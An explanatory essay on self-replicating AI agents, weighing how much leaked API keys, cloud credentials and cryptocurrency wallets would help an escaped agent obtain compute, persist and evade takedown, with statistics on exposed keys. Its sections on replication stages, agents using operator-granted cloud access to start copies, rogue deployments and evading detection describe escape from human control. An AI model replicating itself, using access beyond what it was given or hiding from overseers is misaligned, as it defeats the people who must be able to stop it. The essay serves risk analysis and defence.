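# Leaked credentials and open payment systems as resources for self-replicating AI agents

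## What an AI agent needs to copy itself and keep running

A self-replicating AI agent is a program that is built around a language model and can set up running copies of itself without a human's direction. Safety researchers worry about such programs mainly because one that has spread keeps running until somebody finds and stops every copy. Each copy needs compute, meaning processors and running time, and an agent that had escaped its operator's control would have to steal that compute, receive it from someone or pay for it. Leaked access keys and cryptocurrency are two possible ways to get it. How much they would help depends on what a copy consists of and what it uses while running.

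### What a copy consists of

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a second program, called a harness or scaffold, runs it in a loop. The harness gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It then carries out the action specified in the model's output, returns the result to the model and repeats the process, sometimes for hours. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Everyone else sends requests to a company that has them, which runs the model and returns the output. Running a trained model is called inference, and companies usually bill for it by the amount of text processed.

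Whether an agent has copied itself depends partly on which of these components the definition requires it to move. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, requires the prompts, the weights and the harness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires nearly the same components: weights, application code and the software environment they run in, all deployed on other machines without human supervision. Under either definition, an agent that runs on a closed commercial model cannot replicate, because the weights stay on the company's servers, where the agent has no more access to them than any other customer.

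Yet that agent could start a second instance of itself on another machine, with the same instructions, memory and tools, and connect it to the same commercial model. Anyone trying to shut it down would then have two agents to deal with. Autonomous replication is therefore best understood as covering both cases. In weight replication the model's weights move too. In API-dependent replication the agent copies only the small files that define it, and buys or steals model access from a provider. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

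### Fifty kilobytes against a terabyte

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, gives an idea of how little an API-dependent copy has to carry. A few text files, holding things like instructions and personality, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and they come to about 50 kilobytes. The rest is free software that any machine can download. For comparison, take a model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in two bytes:

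500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

1 terabyte ÷ 50 kilobytes = 20,000,000

Over a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the 50 kilobytes take 0.04 seconds and the terabyte takes a little over nine days. Between data centres, at one gigabit a second, the terabyte takes a little over two hours. Bandwidth alone would therefore not prevent weight replication, although a company's security staff could notice a transfer of that size.

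Hardware is the harder obstacle to overcome. Air and colleagues ran models of 27 and 35 billion parameters on a single A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model of 122 billion parameters on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model would need 244 gigabytes, but the two H100s hold only 160, so the test presumably used a compressed version. A 500-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would need thirteen 80-gigabyte processors just to hold its weights. An API-dependent copy needs only a small rented server, because the model runs on the provider's processors.

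An API-dependent copy is small, but it calls its provider at every step, and if the provider cuts it off, only a folder of text files is left. Air and colleagues point out that a copy that carries its own weights has no outside dependencies once the transfer is complete. A model provider therefore can't stop it by cutting off access. It still runs on somebody's hardware, though, and the owner can switch it off.

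In practice the two kinds can overlap. An agent's text files will work with more than one model, and some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agent that lost its commercial provider could in principle switch to another provider, or run one of these open-weight models on hardware it had obtained. Whether it would still function over long tasks depends on the model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. With a lag that short, the open models an agent could fall back on improve almost as fast as the most advanced models.

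### Four stages

AISI tracks replication with a set of tests, RepliBench, that sorts the tasks into four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining compute or the money for it, replicating onto that compute, and persisting there. A closed model's weights have to be taken from the company that holds them, while an open-weight model's can be downloaded. Replication that relies on an API skips this stage. The tasks for obtaining compute include buying it from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Replicating onto compute means installing a copy on the new machine and getting it to run. Persisting means that the copy stays there and keeps its access, even if others try to remove it.

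The strongest models of 2025 did better on the early stages than on the late ones, and two of them scored above 60% on a subset of the tasks. But an agent loose on the internet would have to complete the stages in sequence without being detected. If it had an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). AISI judged in that report that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. That judgement is a year old and covers models released up to October 2025, so it is a poor guide to current models' abilities. The division into stages is still useful because it shows where defenders can intervene.

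### Keys, credentials and wallets

Most compute requires an account. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use a paid service on the key owner's account. The software sends the key with each request. Google Cloud's *API Keys Overview* explains that the service uses the key to tie the request to a customer's project for quotas and billing. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number, since anyone who obtains and uses the key runs up charges for its owner.

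A language model key gives access only to inference, while a cloud credential gives control over resources such as servers and storage. According to *Secure access keys*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), anyone who has a customer's access keys has the same level of access as the customer. Owners can limit the damage by giving each key only the permissions it needs. An API-dependent copy could use a stolen model key for inference but would still need a machine to run its harness. A copy with its own weights would not need the model key, but it would need a cloud credential with permissions and spending limits that covered several expensive processors.

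Revoking a credential makes it stop working, and rotating it means revoking it and issuing a replacement. Some credentials, such as AWS's temporary ones, expire on their own after a short period, but AWS's long-term keys stay valid until someone revokes them. Revocation blocks new requests, but a server already started with a stolen cloud credential keeps running until the account's owner finds it and shuts it down. Spending limits cap how much a thief can use before anyone notices the theft.

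To pay for compute, an AI agent needs a payment rail, which is a system that moves money. Banks and card companies run closed rails. They decide who may join, and they carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity before providing a service. An AI agent has no legal identity to present. Cryptocurrency networks are open rails, which anyone can join without approval. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a wallet as a device or program that stores private keys, the codes that authorise payments. In a self-custodial wallet the user alone controls the private key, while with third-party custody a company such as an exchange holds it and can ask who the user is.

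Anthropic can deactivate an API key that it issued, but no company issues the private key of a self-custodial wallet, so nobody can revoke it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, calls these wallets "unhosted". Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) treats payments between them as a key vulnerability because no regulated firm takes part. Money in such a wallet can sometimes be frozen, though. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies that aim to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar, and several jurisdictions require their issuers to build in the ability to freeze coins or block particular addresses. The company that sells the compute can also run its own KYC check, whatever the currency.

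### Three ways to obtain compute

An agent's operator ordinarily supplies its accounts, servers and means of payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes today's agents as dependent on a human sponsor in this way, and as trivial to shut down, since the sponsor can end the process or revoke the credentials. But an agent can also use what its operator supplies to replicate. Suppose somebody gives an agent access to a cloud account for a routine job, and the agent uses it to start a second server and install a copy of itself there. The copy has everything it needs to keep running until the operator looks at the bill or the list of running servers. Measures against leaked keys and anonymous payments would not prevent this, because the agent has used neither.

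Exposed credentials can let an AI agent use someone else's account. The clearest recent example involves human thieves rather than a rogue AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models over three weeks, or nearly $30,000 a day. Staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages from their own experiments, and because the model's developer had granted the credits for free, there was no bill to alert them and no spending limit. They rotated the credentials once they realised the traffic was not theirs. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for using stolen credentials to run language models at the account owner's expense. METR's case was unusually large, and it is also unusual for a key to have no limit, so $600,000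 is closer to the high end than to a typical loss.

An agent that pays its own expenses needs income or a starting balance. Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers the cost of inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts that it has to repeat. An agent that earns less can run only until its balance is gone. Paying for resources avoids one risk of stealing them, which is that a victim may notice the charges. But the agent then depends on a supplier, who can close its account.

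### Getting compute once and keeping it

Each of these routes can yield compute on a given day, but replication becomes hard to reverse only if the compute lasts. The METR thieves obtained a great deal of inference but lost access when the key stopped working. According to Qu and colleagues, even a funded agent remains tied to a particular host or to an account that requires an identity, and whoever shuts down that host disables the agent regardless of its balance.

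A line of copies survives when it brings new working copies online faster than others take them down. If defenders remove the average copy after two days, each copy must produce more than one working successor in that time, on average, for the population to grow. If defenders cut the time to two hours, the agent must replicate twenty-four times as fast. This calculation works best for copies on separate accounts because it treats each takedown as a separate event. If a hundred copies share one stolen API key as their only access to a model, they all stop when the provider revokes it. An agent that relied on stolen access would therefore need a continuing supply of new credentials, which is much harder than finding one that works.

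METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents that operate on their own while no human knows about them or has approved them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact non-public information and could have withdrawn silently, which makes the exercise less reliable as an audit.

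## Three views of how much exposed keys and crypto payments matter

People who write about self-replicating agents mostly agree on the mechanics. They disagree about which resource is hard to get, and so about how much exposed keys and cryptocurrency matter. Some think an agent can already get everything it needs. Others expect it to run short of something that a stolen key or a wallet can't supply for long, such as a capable model or a steady income. A third group focuses on the companies that sell compute, model access and payment services, which could cut an agent off if they chose to. Most of the people quoted below hold more than one of these views, and one of them gives the best argument against the side he takes.

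### Resources within reach

In March 2026, a few weeks after OpenClaw became popular, an AI safety researcher who writes as eggsyntax argued that API-dependent replication was close. To start a copy, an agent has to put its text files on a server and get the agent framework to run there. eggsyntax judged both steps to be well within the abilities of the models of the time. The remaining obstacle is paying for the server, but small servers are cheap, and some hosts give them away to attract customers. An agent may also have money from the start, because its operator gave it a card number or left a payment account open.

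Such resources run out, and eggsyntax accepts that an agent would eventually have to raise money. People were already experimenting with agents that bet on prediction markets, took freelance work or launched their own cryptocurrencies. Many failed and some succeeded, though hype made it hard to tell how many. There is reason to expect more successes, since an agent that can do a task at all can do it for much less than a person would charge. An agent could also ask for donations, entertain people or run scams. Once some agents have money, others can earn it from them. A human might also help at any stage, either for pay, because they were persuaded to, or because they believe agents should be free.

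The post's claim about cryptocurrency is more tentative. Card companies can easily close a card, but eggsyntax was unsure how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency completely, and suggested that agents might move to new coins faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. That suggestion is the weakest step in the argument, because anyone can issue a new coin, but a company that rents out servers has no reason to accept it. The currencies that would matter to a replicating agent are the established ones and stablecoins, and FATF's report on unhosted wallets notes that stablecoin issuers can often freeze their coins.

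This reasoning barely depends on stolen credentials. If it is right, the problem would remain even if providers revoked every leaked key. Exposed keys would still help an agent get started, because free inference would give it more time to find an income.

Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly, makes a bolder case about payments in *Crypto was not made for humans* (2026). He argues that the traditional monetary system lets only people, businesses and governments own money. Connecting an agent to somebody's bank account doesn't solve this, because nobody has settled how to apply money-laundering checks to an agent or who is liable when it acts alone. A crypto wallet avoids these questions, he says, because it is code, and an agent can hold and send funds with it as easily as it can request a web page.

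Qureshi adds that the features that make cryptocurrency frightening for people are hardly a problem for a machine. After ten years in the industry, he is still nervous when he signs a large transaction, because no bank will stop him from paying the wrong address. An agent can check every address every time without getting tired. It can also analyse a smart contract, an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms, and work out in advance what will happen. This is harder with a legal contract, because the outcome of a dispute depends on the jurisdiction, the judge and the jury.

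The argument implies that a self-replicating agent would not need to hack anything if it could earn cryptocurrency and spend it on compute. Qureshi cites a project whose agents must earn their own computing costs as a sign that this has begun. He has a large financial interest in the matter because Dragonfly, which managed about $4 billion and had just launched a $650 million fund when he wrote, would profit if agents became heavy users of cryptocurrency. His description of how a wallet works is accurate and easy to check, but his forecast that agents will prefer wallets to banks deserves more caution. Replicating this way would also require a seller of compute who accepts the money without asking who is paying.

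### The comparison with computer viruses

In the post, eggsyntax argues that replicating agents are likely to appear but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and compares them to computer viruses as a nuisance. Like a virus, such an agent needs a host system and may serve any purpose, from mischief to profit. Viruses have wasted a great deal of money and time and damaged trust without endangering civilisation. The harms eggsyntax finds easiest to foresee are cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam and the use of other people's compute. Criminals already do all of this, and agents could do more of it at lower cost. eggsyntax considers weight replication a graver danger because a model able to steal its own weights would be capable enough to threaten a takeover.

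In a later comment, eggsyntax estimated a less than 20% chance that replicating agents would cause serious harm during 2026, excluding scams started by humans, and expected to keep revising this estimate.

The resemblance to a virus is only partly reassuring. Emotet, a family of malicious software, was spreading again within a year of a joint operation in 2021 in which law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests. Unlike Emotet, an agent can try something else when its first approach fails. Agents would also be subject to selection, because a copy can alter the files that define it, and alterations that help it survive and spread would become more common in later copies even if nobody intended them to.

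An API-dependent agent is easier to stop than a virus in one respect, though, because it needs a model provider to answer its requests at every step, while a virus runs on the machine it infects. That difference may not last. In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and several partner institutions built a prototype worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) that runs open-weight language models on the computers it takes over.

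### What might be scarce instead

Several people who replied to eggsyntax's post thought it underestimated the cost of a capable model. One of them was running an OpenClaw agent for complex research, which was expensive because the agent needed one of the best commercial models and a lot of input text at each step to be useful. This reader could imagine an agent swindling people out of cryptocurrency and buying model access from a disreputable reseller, but doubted that this would earn enough to support many copies.

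The same reader found the agent too passive to replicate. It kept stopping to ask for permission, even when the reader wanted it to carry on. The reader thought that someone who deliberately set up such an agent to spread would fail, because the model, however intelligent, was not inclined to do so. The reader expected this to change once open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, caught up with the commercial models of early 2026. The reader guessed that this would take six to nine months, a period that ends in December 2026. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, which gives roughly the same date.

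Qureshi himself raises a more durable objection, about income. In a podcast interview two weeks after his essay, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), he argued that an agent can't support itself by taking jobs. An agent that works for hire is in effect reselling inference. Its customers can buy the same inference from the company that made the model, so they have no reason to pay the agent more than that company charges.

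A made-up example shows where he and eggsyntax disagree. Suppose a job takes $5 of inference and a human freelancer would charge $50 for it. If the agent competes with the freelancer, it can charge $20 and keep $15. If it competes with the customer's own subscription to the same model, the price falls towards $5 and nothing is left for the server or for failed attempts. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much skill it takes to get good work out of a model. It currently takes some skill, which an agent could charge for, but the margin should shrink as models become easier to use.

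Qureshi thinks the other legal sources of income are just as unpromising. If an unmodified model could make money by trading, a large trading firm would already be running thousands of copies of it over faster connections. Founding a business takes an idea that nobody else has had, and an agent with no unusual instructions or experience will tend to try what every other copy of the model has tried. A person can avoid this by giving the agent a distinctive idea at the start. He expects self-supporting agents without one to survive like plankton, in odd niches on spare resources. In March 2026 he told Bankless that a thriving economy of independent agents was not close, because an agent left alone for a week would end up repeating itself without making progress, but he expected the time an agent could work unattended to keep growing quickly.

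The argument about reselling depends on everyone paying for inference. An agent with a stolen key doesn't pay, so it could do the $5 job for $3 and keep all of it, at the key owner's expense. Exposed keys matter for income as well as access because they can make an unprofitable agent profitable for as long as the keys work.

Qureshi himself allows one large exception, crime, because an agent can't be jailed and can work around the clock at scams and hacking. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent that adjusts its tactics to increase its revenue might drift into crime if it pays better than honest work, even if the agent's creator had a harmless purpose. It is unclear how many agents crime could support, because human criminals already compete for the same victims and stolen keys, and they use AI too.

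Another reply to eggsyntax pointed out that agents were bad at holding on to money. The commenter estimated that one unit of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, would buy a copy about 500 million tokens of inference (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure text). The copy would have to become self-supporting before it used them up, without losing the money or giving it away. If a hundred copies split the same sum, each would get about 5 million tokens. The commenter expected successful replicators to be of this second kind, produced in large numbers with little invested in each, like the young of animals that lay thousands of eggs. They would quickly fill any niche that could support them. On this view, a shortage of income limits how many copies can exist at once but does not prevent replication. The commenter gave even odds of seeing such agents by the end of 2026.

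Staying hidden may be harder for an agent than getting started or earning money. One reader noted that most cryptocurrency payments leave a public record and that a growing population of agents would leave a conspicuous trail. eggsyntax replied that model providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day. The 500 million tokens in the example above would be 0.005% of ten trillion, so nobody is likely to notice a single copy by its volume alone.

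However, an agent that has started successfully still has to escape notice every day, so its chance of surviving falls over time. If a copy had a 99% chance of going undetected on any given day, it would have a 74% chance of lasting a month and a less than 3% chance of lasting a year (0.99^365). A lineage can last longer by replicating, but every new copy needs its own server and model access, which gives defenders another chance to find it.

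### Who can cut an agent off

The longest public argument about intermediaries was in an online forum in 2024, before OpenClaw existed. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, had written that an agent able to pay for its own processors and adapt to attempts to shut it down might be impossible to get rid of. Defenders would have to find every copy, because any they missed could start replicating again.

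Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI early that year and co-authored Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), a paper on computing power and AI, did not find this compelling. He thought replicating agents would live on the fringes of society and spend their time evading the people trying to shut them down. To remain a serious threat, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less compute. Once they spent large amounts of money, they would have to deceive the police as well. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute.

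Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the legitimate market could be locked down. That would mean controlling who buys or rents servers with eight H100 processors, a common configuration, and he thought this could be quite difficult. He guessed that the weights of a powerful future model might take up 5 terabytes even when compressed, which would fit on eight to twelve such servers. An order of that size, 64 to 96 processors, is modest by industry standards.

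Hjalmar Wijk agreed with Greenblatt. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Wijk was one of the two researchers who led METR's 2026 study of rogue deployments. He argued in 2024 that there were many untracked processors around the world, that many sellers asked few questions about identity, and that strict rules in some countries would leave lax rules in others. Another participant said they had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. Wijk also compared a population of agents to an insurgency or a hacker network, which governments have found very hard to eliminate. If the agents operated as dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, losing one cell would not expose the rest.

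Wijk and Ngo disagreed less than it seemed. Wijk did not claim that rogue agents could obtain 5% or more of the world's AI processors, and he thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. Ngo was thinking mainly of operations that spend millions of dollars. Intermediaries may well be able to keep the population of agents small but not eliminate it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of METR's own analysis of rogue replication, METR leans towards Wijk's view and found no decisive barrier to such agents growing in number.

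They disagreed more about whether a small surviving population would matter. Ngo compared worrying about it to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far worse. He thought misaligned models that companies deliberately deploy for sensitive work were the greater danger. Greenblatt worried that governments might one day need to slow AI development, and that powerful AI systems loose in the world could make a serious attempt 20% less likely to work.

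Everyone in that exchange was thinking of agents that carry their own weights and need powerful processors. Intermediaries have more control over an API-dependent agent, because either the host or the model provider can stop it. In March 2026, eggsyntax said that only a handful of companies offered models good enough to sustain an agent over long tasks, and saw this as a very powerful point of intervention. eggsyntax asked hosts to plan for detecting servers that constantly call model providers, and asked the providers to find ways to recognise and block replicating agents. eggsyntax also suggested that financial firms consider when signs of an agent should trigger stricter KYC checks.

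*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already proposed identity checks on compute customers for the United States, on the grounds that the most advanced models need so much compute that the companies supplying it are a natural point of control. That reasoning applies to a customer who rents thousands of processors, but hardly to an agent that runs on one small server and sends its requests to a model hosted elsewhere. For that agent, the model provider would have to do the check.

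An intermediary willing to cut off self-replicating agents still has to identify which customers they are. The forum user causalitylimited, replying to eggsyntax, observed that defenders can't read an agent's files and have to judge it by its behaviour, which only infrastructure companies and model providers can see. Most signs of replication, such as new servers and automatically created accounts, are also signs of ordinary software deployment. causalitylimited expected an arms race as agents learned to blend in. Another user, who runs an identity registry for agents and so has an interest in the answer, recommended checking a wallet's age, since anyone can create a wallet in seconds but can't give it a two-year history. A seller could do this without learning the customer's name, though it would also count against every honest newcomer.

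Those who could stop a self-replicating agent may not be willing to. One participant in the 2024 exchange knew of no law against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeys the law, and put the chance that humanity would hunt down all such systems at only around 60%. Companies have strong reasons to act against stolen keys, because the owner complains and may refuse to pay. They have much less reason to turn away an agent that pays its bills and does no visible harm. If intermediaries are the obstacle to replication, then open payment systems are a more serious weakness than stolen keys, because they let an agent be a paying customer. A refusal by one company may also achieve little if another will accept the agent. Qu and colleagues warn that agents could move between infrastructure providers and jurisdictions while paying over networks that require nobody's permission.

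### The disputed facts

Much of this disagreement is about things researchers can count or test. The most basic is how many exposed keys work at any one time, which depends on how many leak and how quickly providers and owners revoke them. If a hundred new working keys leaked every day and each lasted two days, about 200 would be usable at any moment. If each lasted an hour, about four would be. A large count of leaked keys is therefore weak evidence for the view that resources are within reach, unless most of the keys keep working.

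How much an exposed key can spend matters as much as how many keys are exposed. Qureshi told Bankless that some people leave an agent running overnight and find that it has spent something like $300 to no purpose. Thieves used the key stolen from METR at a rate of nearly $30,000 a day, which could have paid for about a hundred such runs. A key with a $100 spending limit would have covered about a third of one.

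A self-custodial wallet involves no identity check, but a purchase also involves a seller, and often an exchange or payment company. It is still unclear whether an agent could earn cryptocurrency and use it to run on rented compute without facing an identity check at any step, and how much compute it could buy that way.

The last dispute is about whether agents can replicate and whether they do so without being told to. eggsyntax called the technical steps trivial, while the reader with the research agent found that the agent would take no action without asking permission. Both were describing the models of early 2026, and both may have been right, because an agent that is able to replicate may still not do so unprompted.

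## How many working keys are exposed, and for how long

People accidentally publish tens of millions of keys and passwords every year, but most of these would not get an AI agent any compute. The most detailed count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a March 2026 report by GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding such leaks. It reported 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, during 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

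### What the count includes

A secret here is any string that lets its holder into a system, such as an API key, a password or a private key. GitGuardian monitors public commits (saved changes to a project's files), of which there were about 1.94 billion in 2025. Its software looks for text that matches a pattern, then uses the context to discard matches that are probably harmless. Specific detectors, which recognise the format a particular company gives its keys, produced 55.4% of the 2025 detections. Generic detectors look for passwords and other strings without a standard format, and they make more mistakes.

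A key that the software recognises may not work. According to GitGuardian's *Validity checks*, the company tests keys where it can by sending a harmless request to the service that issued them. The reply may show that the key works or that someone has revoked it, but the check can also fail, for instance because the service is down, and some services don't allow checks. According to GitGuardian's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software reports a few kinds of key only after a check confirms that they work, because their format is so vague. The company gives no overall figure for how many of the 28.65 million worked when it found them.

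*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls this kind of count "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the result depends on what the detectors cover, how the vendor defines a secret and how it treats duplicates. GitGuardian also benefits commercially from a large total, but it took some steps that lower the total, such as filtering out false positives and excluding projects with abnormally high numbers of leaks. It also recounted earlier years with the same filter, so the 34% rise is not due to a change in the filter.

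The total rose because people published far more code. Public commits grew by 43% over the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.43 = 0.94), and the rise doesn't mean that programmers became more careless. For an agent looking for keys, though, the total matters more than the rate.

The number of leaked secrets for AI services grew much faster, by 81%, to 1,275,105. About 113,000 of these were keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek. Better detection may account for part of the increase. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says it can now identify the provider of some secrets it would previously have classed as generic. Besides language models, the category includes supporting services, such as tools that search the web for a model or connect several models together. Leaked secrets for these services grew five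 times as fast as those for the main model developers.

GitGuardian separately found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a language model to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked at the time. Add-ons for agents leak credentials too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 520 affected add-ons with a total of 1,708 security issues. Most of the issues arose because routine program output containing a credential reached the model, so an agent could come across a key without looking for one.

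### How long a working key lasts

Each year, GitGuardian also retests secrets that it had previously confirmed as valid. In January 2026, 64% of the 2022 group still worked. GitGuardian's website lists figures of 66% for the 2023 group, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

Nearly a quarter of the 2025 group had therefore stopped working by January 2026, about six months after leaking on average if the leaks were spread evenly over the year. After that, keys stop working more slowly. Nearly 70% of the 2022 group still worked in January 2025, so owners and providers disabled less than a tenth of those keys over the following year. A key that still works a few months after leaking seems likely to keep working for years.

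The 77% applies only to secrets that had already passed a validity check, so it would be a serious mistake to multiply it by all 28.65 million secrets from 2025 and conclude that about 22 million still worked in January. In the configuration files, 2,117 of the 24,008 secrets were working. If those lasted as well as the rest of the 2025 group, about 1,630 would still have worked in January (2,117 × 0.77). Multiplying all 24,008 by 77% gives about 18,500, which is about eleven times as many.

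The retest also combines results for every kind of service that GitGuardian can check, so it doesn't show how long a leaked key for a language model keeps working. Some providers may revoke their keys much faster than others.

### Other measurements

Two more collections in GitGuardian's report have similar shares of working secrets. The first came from an attack in which malware collected secrets from 6,943 machines. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the stolen data, and at least 3,760 of them (11%) still worked. The second came from private systems that companies had left open by mistake. Of the 80,000 secrets in these systems, 10,000 worked. The share that worked was much higher for cloud credentials, at 47% in one type of system and 60% in another.

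The best independent check is *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Stanford and two other universities. The team searched 10 million websites, as they stood in September 2025, for credentials to 14 services. Of about 2 million candidates, only 1,748 (less than 0.1%) worked, but almost all the failures came from one loose search pattern that matched ordinary web identifiers. The results for services with distinctive key formats are more informative. Of 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, 181 worked (about 17%), as did 283 of 1,515 apparent AWS credentials (19%). Most of the rest were well-formed keys that had already been revoked or replaced.

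These figures allow a very rough estimate that GitGuardian does not make. If between 8.8% and 18% of the 1,275,105 AI-service secrets worked when they leaked, about 110,000 to 230,000 working keys leaked in 2025, or 300 to 630 a day. If 77% of those lasted until January 2026, between 86,000 and 177,000 would still have worked then. These percentages come from other collections of keys, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. Even if it were several times lower, thousands of working keys would be public at any one time, which supports the view that an agent could find one. But "AI service" includes search tools that run no model, and the estimate does not cover how much could be spent with each key.

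No independent study has reproduced the 28.65 million figure, and counts of exposed secrets vary greatly with the method. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a December 2025 scan in which the security company Intruder found about 42,000 exposed tokens of 334 types across about 5 million web applications. Demir and colleagues searched twice as many sites and reported far fewer credentials, but they covered only 14 services and counted only credentials that worked.

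Demir and colleagues support GitGuardian's finding that working keys last a long time. They searched older copies of the same websites for their 1,748 credentials, which had been public for 12 months on average and in some cases for five years. OpenAI and cloud credentials tended to be exposed for less time.

Demir and colleagues' 12-month average doesn't show how long a typical leaked key lasts, because a search on a single day mostly finds long-lived keys. Suppose 100 working keys leak every day, and half of them last one day and half last 100 days. On any given day, about 50 short-lived keys and 5,000 long-lived ones will work, so a search will find almost only long-lived keys, even though half of all leaked keys stop working within a day. The long-lived keys are still the ones that matter to an agent searching on a particular day.

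*Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 444 iPhone apps with AI features and found that 282 exposed access to language models that an outsider could use. The researchers told the developers and tested again 90 days later, when 66 of the 282 apps, or 23%, still answered the test request. The paper's summary reports that 72% remained exploitable, but that figure counts every app that had not demonstrably fixed the problem, including 83 whose servers could no longer be reached. Access through these apps therefore disappeared much faster than GitGuardian's retests would suggest, although the developers had received a warning and some of the apps had shut down.

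Warnings don't always work that well. Demir and colleagues also notified the owners of the websites they had studied. The number of working credentials in their daily checks fell from 1,175 to 865 in two weeks, and to 660, still more than half, after nearly six months.

### From a detected string to usable compute

A working key would be useful to an agent only if it belonged to a service the agent needed, had the right permissions and had some credit or quota left.

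The working secrets in agent tools' configuration files give some idea of how many exposed keys are for the right service. About 37% were database logins and keys for two web search and crawling tools, which might be valuable to a thief but could not be used to run a language model or rent a server. Another 11% were keys for Perplexity, which sells AI-generated answers based on web searches, and 19% were Google keys, which can give access to many services.

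A key can also become more useful after it leaks. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes a scan in which Truffle Security, another company that sells leak detection, found 2,863 working Google keys. Their owners had made them public for purposes such as displaying maps, as Google advised at the time. Each key later gained access to Google's Gemini models when someone turned on Gemini in the same project. A count made before then would have classed these keys as harmless. Google began restricting them after Truffle Security reported them.

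There is much less data on permissions. Demir and colleagues measured them in detail only for the 119 GitHub tokens they found. One token gave access to 3,496 software projects, and others to none. For cloud credentials, they give individual examples. A large international bank had exposed AWS credentials with full control over several services. Another organisation said that its public AWS key could only add data to a single stream, which would be no use to an agent that needed a server. Several owners wrongly believed their keys were similarly limited. Nobody has published the share of leaked cloud credentials that could start a server, let alone one with the processors needed to run a large model.

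Gao and colleagues found possible model access in 421 apps. In 44 of these, they classed the credential as genuine but restricted, for reasons that included missing permissions, a used-up quota, suspended billing and technical protections that blocked the test. They limited their test requests to avoid running up costs for the developers, so the 282 successes show only that each app's access could pay for one very short reply.

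None of these studies measured how much money could be spent with a working key, and outsiders could hardly measure this without spending the owner's money. The companies that issue the keys know the limits and balances but have not published them for leaked keys. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a few keys could account for most of the compute. Matching the $600,000 theft from METR would take 120,000 keys with $5 left on each, about as many as the low estimate above for all the working AI keys that leaked in 2025. Many leaked keys may well have balances this small, since more than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

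Counting keys also misses access that doesn't require one. In 92 of the apps that Gao and colleagues tested, the developer had kept the model key safely on a server, but the server passed on requests without checking who had sent them. This access is more limited than what a key gives, because the developer's server determines what a request can do.

### Leaks at expert organisations

Employees of AI developers and of the US government have also leaked valuable keys. According to KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, an employee of the AI developer xAI leaked a key in 2025 that for two months could have let anyone use the company's private models. That July, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models. Either key could have supplied an agent with inference, at least until the key reached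 a spending limit.

One leak in 2026 involved the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other American organisations on how to prevent such leaks. In May, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a CISA contractor had kept passwords and cloud keys for the agency's internal systems in a public GitHub project named "Private-CISA". The project had existed since 13 November 2025, and the contractor had switched off a GitHub setting that blocks people from publishing secrets.

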